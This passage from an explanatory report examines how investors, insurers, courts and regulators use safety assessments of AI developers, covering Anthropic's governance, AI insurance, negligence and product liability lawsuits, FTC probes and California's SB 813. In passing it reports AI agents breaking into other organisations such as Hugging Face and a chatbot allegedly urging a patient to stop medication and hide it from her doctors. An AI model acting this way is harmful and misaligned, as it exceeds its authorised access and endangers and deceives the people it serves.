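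Investors were just as keen on SpaceX in June, when the latest AI Safety Index gave xAI, its AI business, a D. The low grade didn't stop SpaceX from raising a huge amount of money. This doesn't prove that investors ignored the grade, since most of them may have cared more about rockets and satellites than about xAI.

### How share prices react to incidents

Researchers use event studies to try to isolate the effect of one piece of news on a share price. They estimate how much the price would have moved with the market that day and subtract this from the actual change. If a developer's shares fall 5% after an incident and would have fallen an estimated 2% with the market anyway, researchers attribute the other 3 percentage points to the incident.

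*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) applied this method to companies that had announced security breaches. The companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. That figure measures what investors expected a breach to cost the company. The harm to customers whose data leaked might have been much larger or smaller.

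Doing the same for the AI incidents of summer 2026 is difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, with no daily share price, when they disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. The share prices of their listed investors would not help much. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion. If an incident cuts the developer's value by 5%, the investor loses $10 billion, or 0.3% of its own value, which is well within an ordinary day's movement.

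Investors' reactions to other AI news are hard to interpret. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Google's chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. But Microsoft had just announced an AI-powered search engine, so investors may have been more worried about competition than the error.

In September 2026 the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in two days after Amodei called for slower development. Hindustan Times reports that traders feared lower spending on chips, and that shares recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. If the traders' explanation is right, investors sold because they expected a slowdown to reduce spending, and were reassured partly by hearing that it would not. A developer that depends on such investors for money will find it harder to slow down.

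### A public benefit corporation with a trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal structure meant to let it put safety ahead of profit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Being a public benefit corporation protects directors who want to be cautious. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than advisers thought it was worth, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he would be a bad owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

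Being a public benefit corporation does not oblige a company's directors to make any particular sacrifice. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a person harmed by an AI model cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware also requires the company to report regularly on how it has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti writes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

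NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic's warning that its public purpose may lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. Investors who care only about returns should count this as a possible cost, but those who object to careless development may see it as the best reason to buy shares.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep directors committed to the company's purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it chooses could.

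Several details make the trust weaker than it first appears:

- The agreement that governs the trust is not public, and trustees elect their own successors, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.
- In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. Its three directors faced three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.
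- The founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, according to Mowshowitz, who also thinks the trust looks more like a general governance body than a safety one.

Legal power may also be hard to use. OpenAI's board was entitled to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days after staff and investors rebelled. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that episode in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* and asks who could say no at Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees have not yet had to answer that question in public. If they tried to stop a profitable model, they would face employees whose savings depend on the share price, as OpenAI's directors did.

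Analysts take governance into account. In June, PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" but projected a score between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing appeared. The uncertainties included whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. These affect how predictable the company is for investors, which is separate from whether the trust would make it safer.

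### Shareholder proposals and founders' votes

Shareholders unhappy with a company's conduct can propose a resolution at its annual meeting, for example asking the company to publish its rules on AI. Such resolutions are usually advisory, but strong support can embarrass the board into acting. In 2024 a proposal for a report on AI won 37.5% of the vote at Apple, and a similar one won about 43% at Netflix. Both were good results for proposals that management opposed.

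Companies then gained more freedom to keep proposals off the ballot. SEC staff used to review most requests to exclude proposals, but in November 2025 they announced that they would stop reviewing nearly all of them until autumn 2026. A fall in the number of AI proposals in 2026 would therefore not show that investors had lost interest.

Anthropic's founders can block any shareholder proposal. Through a company they own together, they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which The Standard reports include shareholder proposals. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so while all seven remain, four of them can outvote all other shareholders. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the company's warning that shareholders may find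 it difficult to replace directors and managers.

Founder control also makes support for shareholder proposals look weaker. If ordinary shareholders at Anthropic backed a proposal as strongly as Apple's did, it would get 37.5% of the remaining 49.9% of votes, or 18.7% overall. Counting the ordinary shares separately gives a better measure of what investors think.

The structure could make Anthropic safer or more dangerous, because the founders can ignore investors who want a model released as well as those who want it delayed. Investors have little power to correct the founders, so an assessor should look particularly closely at the founders' motives. The technology companies that bought shares in the private placement generally have no votes, though Google and Nvidia can pressure Anthropic as its suppliers.

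### How insurers question developers

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than an auditor paid by the developer. Insurers usually start with an application form. For AI, useful questions would cover who tested the model, which incidents the developer has had and what customers use the model for.

Insurers can seek to cancel a policy if the customer gave false answers when applying for it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy against cyberattacks because the customer, International Control Services, had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of a password). The customer agreed to give up the cover. A developer that exaggerates its testing when applying for insurance could likewise find itself uninsured when it needs to make a claim.

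Suppose an insurer offers developers $50 million of cover. Careful developers have a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, and careless ones have a 4% chance. The insurer would pay an average of $500,000 a year for each careful developer and $2 million for each careless one. If it can't tell them apart and expects equal numbers of each, it must charge each developer at least $1.25 million a year to cover expected claims. Careful developers may then go without insurance, which would push the price towards $2 million, much as sellers of good used cars leave the market in Akerlof's model.

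An audit could solve this problem. If it convinced the insurer that a developer was careful, the premium could fall by $750,000 a year, which is more than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate the most basic audit would cost. But a basic audit might not convince the insurer, because the auditors take much of what the developer says on trust.

### Excluding AI risks and pricing them

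Some insurers avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Under such an exclusion, directors might have to pay for their own defence if shareholders sued them over statements about AI.

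An exclusion is weak evidence about any particular developer, since the insurer may apply it to every customer. It mainly shows that the insurer can't estimate the risk or doesn't want it. A business that uses AI should check its policies for these exclusions at renewal, because it may have lost cover without changing anything it does.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first, so the price and terms can depend on the results. These policies suit faults that are frequent enough to measure, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong answers.

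Catastrophes are much harder to insure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. The incident in the earlier valuation example would cost a developer a thousand times the reported $300 million. Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company also says that insurance for some AI liabilities may be unavailable on reasonable terms, or at all.

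The problem is partly that many customers rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely have more than 20. If they all depend on one flaw in a shared model, it will probably have no claims for decades and then face 1,000 at once. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion loss in one year.

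An insurer in this position needs to know which developer's model each customer uses. It may limit how many customers of any one developer it covers, even if that developer has the best safety record.

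## What courts and enforcers do with an assessment

How much an insurer pays for a developer's mistakes depends partly on what the courts decide the developer owes. A court decides whether the developer broke a duty to the person suing and whether that caused the harm, not whether the developer is trustworthy in general. A developer with an excellent record can therefore lose over one bad failure. A careless developer wins if its carelessness hurt nobody. For the person suing, a dated finding about the safeguard that failed is more useful than a low overall grade.

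People have sued AI developers for negligence, selling defective products, deceiving consumers and breaking their founding promises. An assessment could help prove something different in each kind of case.

### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

A developer is negligent if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The best-known way to decide this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

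Suppose a $2 million precaution would prevent an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The precaution costs less than the expected loss if the risk of the accident is above 1 in 2,500. If the foreseeable risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $0.5 million, and a developer can reasonably skip the precaution. If an auditor then warns that the risk is really 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $5 million, and skipping the precaution becomes careless.

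The warning changed how much danger the developer could foresee, even if the model may have been equally dangerous before it, so a court would want to know when the audit arrived and who read it. The developer could reply that the precaution would not have worked well enough. If it would have removed only 30% of the risk, it would have saved $1.5 million on average, which is less than it cost.

A developer that skips an audit because that seems safer could still be negligent, since courts also consider what a reasonable developer would have found out. Suppose the original risk of 1 in 10,000 was an average, because there was a 90% chance that the model was harmless and a 10% chance that the risk was 1 in 1,000. A test that could show which was true would have a 10% chance of saving $3 million (the $5 million expected loss minus the $2 million precaution), so it would be worth $300,000. A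 developer that refused to spend $100,000 on it could be negligent even if nobody had warned it of the risk.

Juries rarely make calculations like these. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and nobody can measure the chance of a rare AI accident precisely. An audit may influence a jury mainly by showing that somebody described the danger in writing and the company did nothing.

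### When the whole industry is behind

Developers may defend themselves by saying that they did what everyone else did. The classic case against this defense is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges and the coal on board in a storm off the American east coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, because a suitable set was cheap and a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

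By the same reasoning, a developer can't escape liability just because its C was close to the best grade on a scorecard. Other companies' practices are still evidence, though. If a scorecard shows that three rivals already take a precaution, the developer will find it hard to argue that the precaution was impractical. If no company takes it, the person suing has to show that it was available and affordable. The AI Safety Index reviewers complained that no company had run controlled trials of whether its model helps people cause harm. That complaint would not be enough to show this, because such trials are much slower and more expensive than installing a radio.

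A developer's own safety framework can also be used as evidence against it. Courts often let a jury consider a company's internal rules without treating them as the legal standard. This limit is sensible, because otherwise a developer that promised more than the law required would be easier to sue than one that promised nothing.

### Chatbots as defective products

In a product liability case, the person suing usually has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. In California, one way to prove that a design was defective is to show that the product's risks outweigh its benefits. An assessment could show how often a model fails, or that a safer design was feasible.

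A court first has to accept that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output.

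Garcia had also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders used to work. She alleged that Google had refused to release their earlier chatbot because of safety concerns. The judge decided that her allegations about what Google knew were enough for her to proceed with a claim that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms they did not publish. No jury tested the evidence, and other courts do not have to follow the judge's early ruling.

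*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced more evidence. Matt and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They also allege that OpenAI compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into a week. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. *From murders to suicides*, a Hindustan Times overview of lawsuits against OpenAI, reports no verdict or settlement in the case.

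If the figure of 377 is right, it is better evidence than any grade, because it concerns this user and shows what OpenAI's systems had detected before he died. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw the flags, or that stepping in would have saved him.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An assessor who tested only short exchanges would have missed this weakness. The admission came too late to show what OpenAI knew when Adam Raine died, but it could matter in later cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents people suing AI companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, eight months after the admission. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence and invasion of privacy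 among the claims in the three suits.

The Habib family also wants an assessment as part of the remedy. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they are asking for limits on children's access to ChatGPT until its safety is independently verified. A court that agreed would have to decide who verifies it and what counts as safe.

Another case relies on a document that OpenAI published voluntarily. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and urged her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their lawyers' argument that OpenAI knew how to build the protection she needed. The lawyers cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for how models should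 behave, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users can't override but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority.

The rulebook shows that OpenAI can rank some rules above others, but not that a strict ban on medication advice would work or do more good than harm. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a ban could leave many of them without useful answers. An assessor could test how many dangerous answers a ban would prevent and how many helpful ones it would block. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on it.

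### Deceiving consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed.

Assessments are especially useful to courts and enforcers because they can show that a specific claim is false. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. Independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. An audit could similarly disprove a developer's claim that it tests every model before release.

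On 30 September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Technology leaders had signed the White House accord on self-regulation the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 15 October that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

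Each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC reportedly plans to question senior executives and send demands to other companies later.

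The marketing materials may matter most. OpenAI's agents harmed another company when they broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in did not in itself deceive ChatGPT customers. The FTC could have a deception case if OpenAI was telling customers that it kept its agents under control while its own records showed otherwise. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, and has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data.

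An investigation does not establish wrongdoing. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the FTC has not said whether it found any violations. If the FTC closes the case quietly, the public may never see the documents, because the agency generally keeps such material confidential. The penalty for a first offence can also be small. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to win refunds for consumers, so the agency often obtains only an order to stop the conduct, with fines of more than $50,000 for each later violation.

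States can bring cases too. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, as Engadget reports. Shareholders who lose money because of a false statement have separate claims under securities law.

### Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He argued that by building a for-profit business they had broken a charitable trust, a duty to use donations for the purpose donors intended. He wanted the court to remove both men and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no promise to stay a non-profit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.

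On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, and the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he plans to appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that an antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still unresolved after the verdict.

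OpenAI won without any ruling that it had kept its promises, so the verdict isn't evidence of its integrity. An assessor can learn more from the documents the court received, which include hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries. In one 2017 entry, Brockman worried that telling Musk they were committed to the non-profit would turn out to be a lie if they became a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI says Musk's side took such entries out of context, but they still bear on the motives and integrity of OpenAI's leaders, which audits and scorecards can rarely examine.

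The case also gives donors and others a reason to act quickly on an assessment. If a 2026 scorecard lists a developer's promise as broken, a court may later decide that anyone who follows the scorecard should have known by then, and count the time limit for suing from that date.

State attorneys general are usually better placed than donors to enforce a charity's promises. Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions with it. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. An assessor with access to board records could check whether they do.

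### Getting a scorecard or an audit into evidence

American courts often refuse to hear evidence about a defendant's general character if it is meant to suggest that the defendant behaved badly on a particular occasion. Lawyers would therefore struggle to use a developer's failing grade for governance as evidence that it neglected a particular safeguard.

The rule against hearsay also limits how a scorecard can be used in court. In general, a court won't accept a statement made outside court as proof that the statement is true, because the other side can't question the person who made it. The AI Safety Index would be difficult to use as such proof, since its reviewers' individual grades are confidential. But the rule allows the same scorecard to be used for other purposes. If a scorecard published in June included a warning that a developer had no system for stopping runaway agents, and the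 developer's managers discussed the warning in July, a claimant could use the scorecard to show that they knew of the concern.

An auditor can testify as an expert. In federal court, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion probably rests on enough facts and a reliable method. METR's check of 100 random messages in the Hugging Face investigation would help show this, because another expert could examine how it was done. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that METR relied on AI agents it often found unreliable, and the person suing could point out that OpenAI chose the subjects.

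The developer's own words are easier to use because the hearsay rule does not stop an opponent from using a company's statements against it. A system card, an email or an answer to the AI Safety Index survey can therefore be evidence. In the survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A lawyer could quote that answer in a case about a delayed warning.

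A developer may try to keep a damaging audit secret by having its lawyers commission it, but this does not always work. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers directed an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the prospect of lawsuits. If an audit does stay secret, the court and the public might not learn what the auditor found.

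Courts also generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by showing that the company fixed the product after an accident, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make fixes. California's courts do allow such evidence in strict product liability cases. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Bowen Wan reportedly died, so her parents may be able to use the withdrawal to support their strict liability claim but not their negligence claim.

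### Causation and arbitration

An accurate assessment can prove that a model is dangerous without proving that it hurt a particular person. Suppose 30 in every million users of a chatbot would have a certain medical emergency anyway, and an audit shows that a flaw raises the number to 50. The flaw causes 20 of the 50 emergencies, so the chance that it caused any one of them is 40%. A claimant usually has to show that the chance is above 50%. With no other evidence, all 50 people would lose if they sued, including the 20 whom the flaw hurt.

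Conversation logs can fill this gap if they show that the person followed the model's advice step by step. In the Wan case, the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication. Her parents allege in their complaint that the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum, which makes their explanation more plausible.

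Developers can also blame the user. In the Raine case, OpenAI attributes any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. If an assessor had already warned that teenagers were using the chatbot this way, OpenAI's argument that the use was unforeseeable would be weaker.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a bill, since enacted, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm or that they could not have foreseen it.

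Some claims never reach a court because the customer accepted an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator. Many such clauses also stop customers from suing as a group, and few people will pay an expert on their own to interpret an audit for a claim worth $200. Arbitration is usually confidential, so assessors don't get the kind of documents that became public in Musk's case.

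In September 2025 a mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said the company argued that the terms limited its liability to $100, which the company denied. Minors can often cancel contracts, and relatives who never agreed to the terms may be able to sue for their own losses. Arbitration clauses do not bind the FTC or state attorneys general, so an assessor who finds many small harms may achieve more by reporting them to these enforcers than by telling customers.

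### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product and covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, not companies. A developer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability.

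The person suing still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier, partly through disclosure. Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. A scorecard or an independent test might be enough to make a claim plausible even if it could not win the case alone.

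Second, the court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company failed to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Even without those facts, a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

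Suppose a patient alleges that a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, and an outside tester found the same mistake in 8% of similar conversations. An American claimant might have to pay experts to work out why the model failed. A European claimant could use the test to seek the developer's internal results. If the developer withheld them, the court would presume a defect. An auditor's finding that the developer had broken its own safety framework would help the patient less, because a company policy is not a mandatory safety rule.

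The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In most countries, a company can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A published assessment that had already described the defect would make this very hard to prove.

### What an audit does under California's SB 813

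California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state officially recognize "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The original bill would have protected certified AI from lawsuits, but lawmakers removed that protection in stages.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the first two versions of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers later dropped the presumption of reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records where the present wording came from, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

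The last two columns of the table are a made-up example that continues the earlier case of a $2 million precaution against an expected loss of $5 million. In it, victims would win 80% of the time against a developer with no audit, so that developer would expect to pay $4 million.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm | Victims' chance of winning | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
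| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | 0% | $0 |
| April 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise | 30% | $1.5 million |
| September 2026 (signed) | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | 70% | $3.5 million |

In this example, skipping the precaution would save a certified developer money under the first two versions but not under the signed law.

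The signed wording covers any audit performed to a standard identified under the law, whether or not a recognised organisation did it. It refers to an audit having taken place, not to a favourable result, and does not specify which side may use it. A developer can cite a good audit as evidence of care, and a victim can presumably cite a bad one as evidence that the developer was warned. The law does not require audits or make a developer liable just for failing to meet a standard.

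An audit can help companies reduce their liability, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says, but a good audit could probably have done so before SB 813. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill's first version, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety standards. The law mainly makes it harder to argue that an audit is irrelevant. It will have little effect until the state identifies the standards, which it must do by the start of 2028, although Governor Newsom has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

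### Whether verified developers deserve protection

Supporters of legal protection want to give developers a reason to volunteer for audits, which a cautious lawyer might otherwise advise against because they cost money and create documents that victims can use in court. With protection, developers would also know in advance what they have to do, instead of waiting for a jury to decide after an accident. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that certification offers a predictable way to manage risk without heavy-handed regulation, though it urges caution about who decides whether companies are making a real effort. A group of academics and other experts who backed the bill thought private bodies could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

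The Senate committee mainly objected that certified developers would have little reason to do more than certification required. It gave the example of a company that notices serious problems with certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the first version of the bill would have stopped the family from suing either the company or the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

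Much of the disagreement depends on whether certification would catch the important risks in time. If a certifier had already made the developer take the $2 million precaution, protection from lawsuits would do less harm. But developers change their models every few months and may discover a danger after they have the certificate. The evidence from Gujarat's factories and from credit ratings also suggests that certifiers would be lenient if developers chose and paid them.

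American law strongly protects the makers of some high-risk medical devices from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a device blocked many state-law claims over its safety. But a public agency had examined the device in detail before the maker could sell it, and the maker generally needed permission for changes that affected safety. A private certificate for an AI model provides neither safeguard.

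Lawmakers could still offer narrower protection than immunity. For example, they could exempt developers that have had a thorough audit from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. The exemption could cover only the risks the auditor examined, and end as soon as the developer learned of a new danger or changed the model significantly. Victims could still recover their losses, and developers would have some reason to give auditors access.
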